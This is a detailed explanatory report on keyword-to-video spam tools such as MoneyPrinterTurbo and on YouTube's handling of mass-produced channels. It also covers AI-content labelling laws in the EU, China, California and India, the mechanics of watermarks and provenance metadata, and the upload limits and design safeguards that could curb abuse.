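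YouTube responded to the complaints by reviewing channels mentioned in hundreds of social media posts. It upheld the vast majority of the terminations, overturned a handful and said it had found no fault in its systems. This is better evidence than the overturn rate, because staff looked at the cases again outside the usual process. But YouTube was checking its own decisions, and it checked only channels whose owners had complained publicly.

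Public attention appears to help owners get removed channels back. Search Engine Journal describes a film-analysis channel, Final Verdict, and a true-crime channel, The Dark Archive, that YouTube restored after their owners posted about them on X. These cases show that some removals were wrong by YouTube's own standards, and suggest that owners with few followers have a worse chance of getting a mistake corrected.

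Mistaken spam removals can affect many people at once. In October 2024 YouTube admitted that it had wrongly removed multiple channels for spam and began restoring them. Their owners also lost access to subscriptions they were paying for, according to Android Authority.

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, lets creators take a dispute to an independent body. The owner of Chase Car, a channel about electric cars, took a case to one. By the owner's account, an automated system demonetised the channel, a human reviewer cleared it, and YouTube terminated it for spam months later. The dispute body found the termination "not rightful", but YouTube hadn't acted on the ruling when the owner last wrote about it.

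Some creators whose appeals fail can ask to open a new channel a year after the termination, under a pilot programme that began in October 2025. They don't get their old videos or subscribers back.

In October 2026, YouTube began testing a 30-day clean-up period that could prevent some of these losses, because eligible owners can appeal before YouTube terminates their channel. Oberoi explains that YouTube must approve any corrections they make, but an honest animator has nothing to correct. If the appeal fails, the animator can save the channel only by deleting every video.

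## What does the law require, and does it reach open-source tools?

The EU, China, California and India all require marks or labels on some AI-made content, but their laws mainly affect large platforms and companies that run AI services. It is much less certain whether they apply to the developer of a free program. The rules cover AI-made content in general and don't mention MoneyPrinterTurbo or similar tools.

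A mark is a signal that software can read, such as provenance metadata or a watermark. A label is something a person can see or hear. The main duties are these:

| Law | Who must act | What needs a mark or label | From | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Providers of generative AI; professional users | Marks on AI-made text, sound, images and video; labels on deepfakes and some text | 2 August 2026; 2 December for marks from older systems | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
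| China's labelling measures and standard GB 45438-2025 | AI services, platforms, uploaders | AI-made text, sound, images, video and virtual scenes | 1 September 2025 | No amount of their own; regulators apply other laws |
| California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942), as amended in October 2025 by AB 853 | AI providers with over a million monthly users; large platforms; sites that host AI code | AI-made images, video and sound, but not text | 2 August 2026 for providers; 1 January 2027 for platforms and hosts | $5,000 per violation per day |
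| India's IT rules, as amended in February 2026 | AI services, platforms, uploaders on large platforms | Realistic AI-made sound and pictures | 20 February 2026 | Platforms can lose their legal protection for users' posts |

### What Article 50 asks for

The EU's AI Act distinguishes between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system and offers it under its own name, paid or free. Under Article 50(2), providers of generative AI must put machine-readable marks on their output and give people a way to detect them. A deployer uses an AI system for anything beyond a purely personal, non-professional activity. Under Article 50(4), deployers must visibly label deepfakes and AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest.

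Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, but a late change, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gave providers of generative systems already on the market until 2 December to add marks. Deployers got no extension, so their labels have been compulsory since August.

Most of the detail comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

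Companies can also sign a voluntary code, which the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* page describes as an adequate way to show compliance. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the part for providers, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*. Companies that don't sign have to persuade the authorities that their own methods are good enough.

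### The Roman Republic video in Dublin

Suppose a woman in Dublin makes the 56-second video on the Roman Republic with MoneyPrinterTurbo. An online language model writes the script, an online speech service reads it in a generic voice, and the pictures are real clips from Pexels. She posts the video on YouTube.

The speech company provides a system that generates synthetic audio, so it must mark the narration and offer a way to detect that it is synthetic. The language model's supplier must also mark the script. It doesn't have to mark the five search terms, because the European Commission exempts very short outputs and text that only machines read.

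The clips need no mark, because Article 50(2) doesn't cover software that only arranges existing material. But using them doesn't exempt the narration, because content that mixes human and synthetic material still counts as synthetic.

The uploader's duty depends first on why she makes videos. Someone who posts purely for pleasure isn't a deployer and doesn't have to label her videos, even deepfakes on social media. But the Commission treats an activity as professional if it brings regular economic benefit or is part of someone's work. The rules therefore cover a channel with advertising income and a school whose teacher makes a video for a lesson.

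A spammer who posts twenty Shorts a day but hasn't yet qualified for YouTube's payments is harder to classify, because he has gained nothing so far but his posting is hardly a hobby. Living outside the EU wouldn't exempt him, because the law applies if he posts a deepfake on the open internet and foresees that people in the EU will see it.

If the woman in Dublin earns money from her channel, the next question is whether her video is a deepfake. The Act's definition covers AI-made sound or pictures that resemble existing persons, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The Commission interprets "existing" to include people who could plausibly exist. A voice is one of the personal characteristics that count. On that reading, a lifelike narrator who doesn't exist could be a deepfake, especially if the likely audience includes children or elderly people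 who would take the voice for a real person's.

There is also a good argument that the law doesn't require a label here. The Commission gives a clone of a podcast's regular presenters as an example of a deepfake voice, and it excludes synthetic voices for fictional characters when nobody is deceived about who is speaking. A generic voice that reads out facts about Rome falls between these examples. She would be wise to add a label, which has no downside for her on YouTube, but the text doesn't clearly require one.

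### When the script needs a label

The rule on public-interest text could matter more for keyword-to-video channels, because the script is often the only AI-made part that contains claims. The rule covers politics, public health, consumer safety, and economic, scientific or cultural developments that the public may debate. It would easily cover a video about Walmart leaving California, but probably not one about the fall of the Roman Republic, unless its script includes lessons for today's politics.

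It is unclear whether a narrated script counts as "text". The Commission defines text as characters that people can read. Subtitles and a written description fit that definition, but a voice reading the same words is audio. An authority could therefore treat the subtitles as a publication that needs a label, but the guidelines don't discuss this case.

Text that a human has reviewed is exempt if a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for it. The review must include at least a fact-check by someone with relevant knowledge. A spelling check or a check by a second AI model isn't enough. MoneyPrinterTurbo has no fact-checking stage, so its users can't rely on this exemption unless they check the script themselves. They should also publish contact details for whoever is responsible, which the owner of an anonymous channel may not want to do.

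### Does the open-source exemption help?

The AI Act's exemption for AI systems released under free and open-source licences doesn't cover Article 50, so an open-source licence doesn't free anybody from that article's duty to mark or label.

Being open source can still affect who counts as a provider. The Commission says that people who publish free and open-source components for AI systems, such as models, tools and software, have no duty under Article 50 if the component isn't itself an AI system. If the woman in Dublin replaces the online voice with an open model running on her own computer, the model's developer may have no duty to mark the narration. The Commission only encourages such developers to include marking. According to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*, the first draft of the code suggested building marking into open models during training, which would make it harder for users to switch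 off.

The next possible provider is harry0703, who wrote MoneyPrinterTurbo. There are good reasons to call the tool an AI system, since it turns a topic into a video with generated words and speech, and harry0703 offers it under its own name. The Commission's example of a provider is a company that offers a generative application, paid or free, that people can use without adding components. If harry0703 is a provider, he can rely on marks the speech company has already added, but he is still responsible for whether they are adequate.

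However, the program contains no language model or voice of its own, and it can't do anything until its user obtains access keys. A lawyer could argue that it is a tool for connecting other companies' AI systems. The Act also defines supply on the market as supply "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not the product is free. A hobbyist who puts code on GitHub may not be engaged in commercial activity, though sponsorship or paid support would weaken that defence.

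RecCloud's online version has no such defence. If RecCloud offers it in the EU, the company is supplying a ready-made AI application under its own name, so it must make sure the output is marked. The duty is uncertain when the same code runs on a home computer.

The Commission also considers a company to be the provider of a new system if it modifies an existing generative system and puts it into service under its own name. A studio that adapted MoneyPrinterTurbo for its own channels might therefore have to provide the marks as well as any labels.

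If the voice model is open, the pipeline is non-commercial and the user makes videos for fun, there may be nobody with a duty to mark the narration. That gap matters little for one hobbyist but more if someone uses the same setup to make a thousand videos, although a person doing that for money would at least be a deployer.

### The same video elsewhere

The other three laws give different answers:

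| Party | EU | China | California | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online voice company | Mark the narration and offer detection | Add an audible label and metadata | Add a hidden mark, if it has over a million monthly users | Add a label and metadata, if the voice counts as realistic |
| Author of the free pipeline | Unclear | Probably nothing, unless the author runs an online service | Nothing below a million users | Probably nothing, unless the author runs an online service |
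| Uploader | Label the video if professional and if it is a deepfake or public-interest text | Declare and label it | Nothing | Declare it, if the voice counts as realistic |
| Platform | Nothing under Article 50 for hosting it | Look for marks and label the video | From 2027, keep provenance data and show it to users | Ask for a declaration, check it and label the video |

China's measures apply most clearly to this video, because they cover synthetic speech whether or not it could deceive anybody. YouTube isn't available in mainland China, so the uploader would use a platform such as Douyin and must declare the AI content there. The platform must check the file's metadata. If it finds no mark and no declaration but detects signs of AI, it must tell viewers that the content is suspected to be synthetic. A speech company may supply audio without an audible label if the user asks for it and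 accepts responsibility, and the company keeps records for at least six months.

California's law doesn't cover text, so the script is exempt. It also places no duty on the uploader. Starting in January 2027, sites that host the code or weights of generative AI systems may not knowingly offer systems that lack the required disclosures, which could affect GitHub. But harry0703 has no duty to add disclosures if his program has fewer than a million monthly users, and it is unclear whether a site breaks the rule by hosting a program whose author was never required to add them. It is also unclear whether a program without its own model counts as a "generative AI system".

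Whether India's rules apply again depends on how realistic the voice is. They cover sound and pictures that seem real and portray a person or event in a way that people are likely to find indistinguishable from the real thing. A lifelike voice might qualify on its own, or only if it seemed to belong to a particular person.

### How the marks work

Provenance metadata is a signed note attached to a file. Under the C2PA standard, the note records which tool made the content and includes a hash of that content. The toolmaker signs the note with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The hash no longer matches if somebody alters the picture or sound, but nobody can check the hash or the signature once the note is gone.

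A watermark is part of the content itself. A simple audio watermark changes each sound sample, *x*, to *x* + *a* × *w*, where *a* is a small number and *w* is +1 or −1 according to a secret sequence. The detector multiplies each sample by its *w* and averages the results. The average is close to *a* for marked speech and close to zero for unmarked speech, because the positive and negative values in unmarked speech almost cancel out.

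These are easier to tell apart in a longer recording, because the random error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. At 24,000 samples a second, a 56-second narration has 1.34 million samples, and the error is about 0.09% of the voice's typical amplitude. A watermark at 1% of that amplitude is almost 12 times the error, so the detector finds it easily. Background music at a fifth of the voice's volume makes hardly any difference. Even if compression destroyed 70% of the watermark, the rest would be about 3.5 times the error. Changing the speed of the narration can do more damage, because the samples no longer line up with the secret sequence. Commercial watermarks are more sophisticated, but they also spread a faint signal over a lot of data.

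Text has much less room for a signal. In one common design, a secret rule divides the vocabulary in two at each step, and the model is made slightly more likely to choose words from one half. If this raises the share of words from the favored half from 50 to 60%, the 140-word Roman script would contain about 84 of them instead of 70. Roughly one unmarked script in a hundred would reach 84 by chance, so one short video is weak evidence. Three hundred such scripts from the same channel would be overwhelming evidence.

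Some people worry that watermarks make AI writing worse, because the model can't always choose the best word. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports that experts reject this claim and that Anthropic has explained how it will mark text from its Claude models.

### Do marks survive the pipeline?

Metadata attached to the narration probably doesn't survive in the finished video, though a good watermark may. MoneyPrinterTurbo mixes the narration with music and writes a new video file. Signed metadata would be lost unless the program copied it across, and even then its hash wouldn't match the new soundtrack. Platforms then compress the upload again, and few provenance signals survived this kind of processing in the tests described earlier.

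The EU code combines both methods for this reason. PLMJ lists signed, time-stamped metadata and an imperceptible watermark among the code's measures. According to Paul Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content*, the Commission hasn't identified any single technique that meets the Act's standard. Detection also has to work across companies. Google is working with ElevenLabs, OpenAI and others on its SynthID watermark (Massin, 2026, *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*). A common detector would help a platform that receives narration from many speech services.

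Nobody in the middle of this chain clearly breaks EU law by losing a mark. Providers must make their marks withstand ordinary changes and deliberate attacks, but only as far as is technically feasible. Compression and format conversion count as standard editing, so they don't create a new duty to mark the result. IPTC (2026) quotes a commitment in the code to keep existing metadata when a signatory's AI system transforms content. That commitment binds only signatories, and MoneyPrinterTurbo's render is ordinary editing. Signatories must also forbid their users from deliberately removing metadata. The Commission encourages platforms to preserve marks but doesn't require them to.

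China prohibits malicious removal of marks, but it isn't obvious that this covers a program that loses metadata as a side effect of making a video. From January 2027, California will bar large platforms from knowingly stripping provenance data where keeping it is technically feasible.

A researcher could easily measure how much gets lost by making a hundred videos with narration from each major speech service, uploading them, downloading them again and running the companies' detectors. A second set with human narration would show how often the detectors raise false alarms.

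### A labelled video can still be spam

None of these labelling rules limits how many videos a person can post. Somebody could post 300 nearly identical Shorts about Roman emperors, each with a correct AI label, and comply with all of the rules. A label also doesn't make unlawful content legal. The European Commission's guidelines state that marks and labels should not affect whether a deepfake breaks other laws, such as those on misleading advertising.

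The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to dealing with volume. It requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, including YouTube and TikTok, to assess and reduce risks to society, such as harm to elections, public health and children. The assessment must consider whether people are exploiting the service with automation or fake accounts. The network of 26 war-news channels that DFRLab identified fits that description quite well. It is less clear that a thousand low-quality alphabet videos would pose a serious enough risk to require action.

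The Act can also cover stock-clip fakes that the AI Act misses. The measures it lists for platforms include prominently marking pictures, sound or video that falsely appear authentic, whatever tool people used to make them. A real clip altered in ordinary editing software could therefore need a warning. But marking is one option a platform may choose, and its overall duty is to reduce the risk.

Consumer law deals with deception by sellers. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits traders from falsely claiming that a product can cure an illness, so using a fake professor to sell a probiotic with such a claim would break it, with or without an AI label. The directive is harder to apply to a true-crime channel that invents murders and earns money only from advertisements, because the false story isn't promoting a product.

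People who sell courses or business schemes can also break consumer law. In September 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission sued Ascend Ecom over promises that AI-powered tools would bring customers thousands of dollars a month in passive income from online shops. The agency alleged that customers had lost at least $25 million. Similar promises about automated video channels could lead to the same kind of complaint.

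### Who enforces the rules?

Enforcement of Article 50 has barely begun. Poland's AI office, which started work on 28 October 2026, is the first national AI enforcement body in the EU to be fully set up, according to 凤凰网科技's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026). The office can inspect companies, order them to correct violations or stop using a system, and fine them. The article mentions no case so far, and notes that common technical standards for marking and detection are unfinished, so companies have to comply before they know all the details.

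The EU's AI Office supervises companies that build an AI system on their own general-purpose model. This would cover Google's speech service if it runs on a Gemini model. National authorities supervise most others, including the uploader in Dublin, and anyone who thinks somebody has broken the rules can complain to these authorities.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small businesses, whichever is lower). If the Act covered Adavia Davis's network as a small business, the maximum fine on its $700,000 in revenue would be about $21,000, or roughly three months of its running costs. That might persuade him to use labels, but an authority would first have to notice that labels were missing and find out who owned the channels. Finding the owner of an anonymous channel in another country could cost more than the fine would bring in.

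The Digital Services Act allows larger penalties, up to 6% of a platform's worldwide turnover, and gives regulators far fewer companies to supervise. In December 2025 the Commission issued its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X. The case concerned misleading verification badges, X's advertising archive and researchers' access to data, not AI spam. But it shows that the Commission is willing to fine platforms, which are more realistic targets than thousands of uploaders.

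### Objections

Labelling rules compel people to say something about their own work, and rules against false content can suppress satire and political speech. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive election deepfakes because it violated the right to free speech. The Transparency Act is narrower because it requires disclosures about how content was made but doesn't regulate whether the content is true. The EU allows a less intrusive label for work that is evidently artistic, satirical or fictional, but the ordinary labelling rule applies to videos that are both creative and informative.

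India's rules give platforms three hours, down from 36, to obey a removal order from a court or the government. A platform with so little time to examine an order may well remove lawful videos to be safe.

A mark that recorded who made a video could also expose anonymous creators. Under the European Commission's guidelines, marks may record only how the content was made, and providers should not process information about its creator. The guidelines also exempt customised synthetic voices that let disabled people communicate their own words. A woman who can't speak could therefore narrate her own script without a mark, as long as the software doesn't change her meaning.

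Compliance is easiest for companies that already have watermarks. Providers can take the cost of a method into account, but the Commission judges technical feasibility objectively, without regard to a particular provider's resources. If harry0703 is a provider, he can't argue that detection is infeasible just because he lacks the staff to build it. He could avoid much of the work by supporting only speech services that mark their output and offer a detector, but users would then lose some of the free and open voices that make the program cheap to run. Anyone could restore those voices in their own copy, since the MIT licence allows it.

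## Could the tools' authors and suppliers limit abuse?

The tools' authors and suppliers could slow mass posting, mainly by controlling uploads, but a determined spammer can replace or avoid almost every supplier. A keyword-to-video pipeline depends on a language model, a synthetic voice, a stock library, a way to upload and a site that hosts its code. The suppliers' rules apply directly to people who use the free tools.

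### The code host

GitHub's *Acceptable Use Policies* prohibit spam, the promotion of get-rich-quick schemes, and "using GitHub as a platform for propagating abuse on other platforms". But they cover content and activity on GitHub, and a program that uploads a thousand videos to YouTube runs outside GitHub. Whether the policies prohibit such a program depends on how broadly GitHub interprets "propagating abuse".

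GitHub's more specific rule for AI tools, *Synthetic Media and AI Tools*, bans projects designed or promoted for making sexual material involving minors, violent extremist propaganda, or sexually explicit media of people without their consent. It doesn't mention spam. *A policy proposal on our approach to deepfake tools and responsible AI* (2024) would also have covered tools for making disinformation, but the current rule doesn't list them. A separate GitHub rule, *Misinformation and Disinformation*, covers misleading content that people post on the site.

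The 2024 discussion shows how GitHub handled a difficult project. A developer with the username iperov objected that under the new policy, only "VIP customers" would get the work. GitHub replied that it hoped the project would stay public with a few modifications, and would expect projects not to link to sites that distribute non-consensual intimate images.

GitHub has left the video tools up. It can hardly have overlooked them, given how popular they are.

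### Language models and voices

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (November 2025 version) forbid using its services for "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation". The ban covers the synthetic voices it sells as well as its language models. OpenAI's *Using Operator in line with our policies* has similar rules for ChatGPT agent, which can operate websites for its user, and also forbids concealing AI's role in a task.

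OpenAI closes some accounts for abuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a banned network that posed as a dating agency to cheat young men in Indonesia. That kind of fraud can be visible in the conversations themselves, but video spam usually isn't, because a request for 140 words on the Roman Republic looks the same whether it comes from a teacher or from someone with fifty channels. The company that supplies the voice has the same problem, since it receives only the script.

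Suppliers can count requests, and would have reason to question an account that requested a thousand scripts a day. But MoneyPrinterTurbo also works with Ollama, a program that runs language models on the user's own computer. If the user generates the voice locally too, there is no AI supplier to notice the volume or close the account.

### Stock libraries

Pexels allows each access key 200 requests an hour and 20,000 a month. A search counts as one request and, according to Pexels' *What steps can I take to avoid hitting the rate limit?*, can return up to 80 results.

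Pexels removes the limits for free if the applicant's software adds something of its own and credits both Pexels and the people who made the clips. The applicant has to show these credits in a mock-up, video or demonstration. The *Guidelines* for python-pexels, a software library for using the service, warn that people who try to work around the limits lose access.

Pixabay has a higher rate limit but stricter rules on use. In a July 2022 copy of its terms, Pixabay allows 100 requests a minute but says the service is "made for real human requests" and forbids systematic mass downloads. A 2026 directory page, *Pixabay API*, gives about the same limit. A pipeline that searches for clips all night would probably break the rules on human use and mass downloads long before it reached the rate limit.

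Agentpedia notes that both libraries' licences also limit misleading uses of the clips and uses of identifiable people. A false report about Walmart over a clip of real shoppers could therefore break the licence, but the library receives only a search for "supermarket", not the finished video.

### The official way to upload

Platforms have the strongest control because every video has to reach them. YouTube and TikTok both offer an official interface that lets other software post videos.

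On YouTube, a developer registers a project with Google and receives credentials for it. According to YouTube's *Videos*, a project can make 100 uploads a day by default, but if it was created after 28 July 2020, its uploads stay private until it passes an audit. YouTube's *Quota and Compliance Audits* adds that a higher upload limit also requires an audit and YouTube repeats its checks periodically.

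The default limit used to be six uploads a day, because each upload used 1,600 of a project's 10,000 daily units, according to YouTube's *Quota Calculator*. YouTube cut this to about 100 units on 4 December 2025, according to *YouTube API Pricing* by Blotato, a company that sells posting software. The change raised the limit about sixteenfold but left the audit requirement in place. It came a month before YouTube's chief executive promised to reduce the spread of low-quality AI content.

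Applicants for a larger allowance must show that their software has "significant independent value" for YouTube and its users, according to YouTube's form. Under YouTube's developer policies, developers may not put their credentials in open-source projects. They also may not split one use across several projects to get a larger allowance, according to YouTube's guide to those policies. So harry0703 couldn't pass one audit and include the approved credentials in MoneyPrinterTurbo for everyone. Each user who runs the program at home would need a separate project and audit.

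The developer policies also forbid automated uploads without the user's "prior specific and express consent", and give users final control over the data that the software publishes. A person who sets up a nightly job has arguably consented to the uploads, but it is harder to argue that they control a title that a language model writes and the software publishes before they see it.

TikTok is stricter. Its *Content Sharing Guidelines* limit unaudited software to posting for five users a day, and only privately. Even with an audit, each account can typically make only about 15 posts a day through the interface, across all the programs it uses. The software should show a preview and the user must choose who can see the post, so an unattended pipeline can't meet the conditions. TikTok also rejects tools that only help people upload to accounts they or their team manage, which describes most home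 installations.

### How many videos could one account publish?

Suppose one computer takes 15 minutes to make each stock-clip video, so it can make at most 96 a day. If each video needs five searches, the Pexels limit of 20,000 searches a month allows about 133 videos a day.

| Step | Limit | Videos a day |
|---|---|---|
| Making the videos | 15 minutes each | 96 |
| Pexels, by the hour | 200 searches | 960 |
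| Pexels, by the month | 20,000 searches | 133 |
| Pixabay | 100 searches a minute | 28,800, if its other terms allowed it |
| YouTube, audited project | 100 uploads | 100 |
| YouTube, unaudited project | Private uploads only | 0 in public |
| TikTok, audited software | About 15 posts per account | 15 |
| TikTok, unaudited software | Private posts only | 0 in public, unless the owner opens each post by hand |

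With audited software, one account could therefore publish up to 96 videos a day on YouTube and about 15 on TikTok. The slowest step on YouTube is the home computer. (Batch mode would stretch the Pexels limit further, because several versions of a video share the same five searches.)

The real maximum on YouTube may be lower. YouTube's *Common uploading errors* describes a further daily limit for each channel, which covers uploads from computers, phones and outside software. YouTube doesn't publish this limit, which can vary by country and is lower for new channels than for those with an established history or a verified owner.

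If the channel limit did allow 96 videos a day, they would cost $5.76 a day at six cents each. In 90 days the channel would post 8,640 Shorts, which would need an average of only 1,157 views each to reach the 10 million that YouTube will require for continued payment from February.

Limits per account also do little against a network of channels. Fifty channels that each post twice a day publish 100 videos daily, and no single channel looks especially busy.

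### Why each control is partial

Tools can upload videos without using the official interface. MoneyPrinterV2 operates a Firefox browser that is already logged in to the user's channel, so the audit and the project's allowance don't apply, although the channel's own daily limit does. TikTok's figure of 15 posts covers only its official interface. A platform that wants to control browser uploads has to recognise the automation.

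People can also pay a company that has its own connection to the platforms. Blotato's plans start at $29 a month, about the cost of making 480 stock-clip videos. Upload-Post's *How do I upload videos to YouTube with an API?* describes a similar service that, by default, makes videos public and sets the declaration of AI content to "false". Such companies depend on the platforms for their business, so YouTube can press them to change a setting far more easily than it can reach thousands of home users.

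Removing the code from GitHub would come too late. When MoneyPrinterTurbo had about 50,500 stars, people had already made 7,200 linked copies of it on GitHub, according to the blog Ludditus. Copies downloaded to private computers would survive any removal, and the MIT licence lets anyone who has one republish it elsewhere.

### Are the authors responsible?

Ludditus thinks GitHub should face fines or even closure for hosting such projects, and asks whether developers should be able to make "such damaging tools" with impunity. The post is insulting, but its case against MoneyPrinterV2 is reasonable. The project openly promises money, and it combines a Shorts generator with an automated Twitter account and a function that writes sales pitches for Amazon products. Someone who wanted to explain vaccination in ten languages would not need most of these features.

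In their authors' defence, the tools have lawful uses. Teachers, charities and researchers benefit from cheap video, and an author can't know who will download a public program. Agentpedia tells people to skip MoneyPrinterTurbo if they plan "unattended high-volume posting". Open-source licences are designed to let users decide how to use the software. A licence that banned spam would be hard to enforce against anonymous channels, and would no longer be open source in the usual sense.

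Defenders can add that deleting the code would mostly inconvenience honest users, since spammers already have copies. That is a good argument against deletion, but it gives little reason to keep the name "MoneyPrinter" or a built-in posting schedule. The authors chose those and could change them without making the tools less useful to honest users such as teachers.

GitHub's policy on AI tools considers how a developer configures and markets a project, which is a sensible way to tell projects apart. If GitHub applied the same test to spam, MoneyPrinterV2 would fare worse than MoneyPrinterTurbo, which promises no income and leaves posting to its users, although its developer, harry0703, kept "MoneyPrinter" in the name.

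The sponsors have some influence too. Ludditus quotes MoneyPrinterTurbo's thanks to PicWish, an image-editing company, for support that pays for continued updates. PicWish could make its money conditional on safer defaults. (The sponsorship also bears on whether EU law treats the project as commercial.)

### Modest design changes

Some projects already have safeguards, including one with an unpromising slogan:

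| Change | Adopted? |
|---|---|
| Review before upload | Partly. MoneyPrinterV2 asks for a yes or no after making a video by hand, but its guide describes no such question for scheduled ones |
| Uploads hidden at first | Yes, in MoneyPrinterV2 |
| Automatic AI declaration | Not described for any of the main tools |
| No bulk upload by default | Largely. MoneyPrinterTurbo describes no upload function, and MoneyPrinterV2's menu offers one or two uploads a day |
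| Automatic credits for stock clips | Not described for any of the main tools |

MoneyPrinterV2's defaults are more cautious than Upload-Post's. Its guide advertises "fully automated video creation and publishing", but by default it uploads videos as unlisted, so only people with the link can find them. The owner has to make each one public in YouTube's own settings. The guide also advises users to preview their videos.

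A user can answer a yes-or-no question without watching the video. A spammer who makes 96 videos a day would need an hour and a half to watch them all, and so would press "yes" without looking. The question is more useful to someone who posts one video a day and would be embarrassed if it showed autumn leaves while the narrator described Caesar's murder.

An automatic AI declaration would be easy to add, because YouTube's upload interface has a field for it and the source of each picture is available to the program. Pixelle-Video could turn the declaration on whenever it generates a realistic scene and leave it off for a cartoon. Honest users would lose little, but the declaration would not reduce the number of videos viewers see.

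Crediting the footage would also help. MoneyPrinterTurbo downloads every clip itself, so it could list the sources in the video's description. Viewers could then see that a "Roman senate" was a clip of actors in costume, and a stock library could find misleading uses of its footage.

Anyone who can edit the code can remove these features in minutes, so the features would mostly affect people who keep the default settings. Nobody has published figures on how many users keep the defaults.
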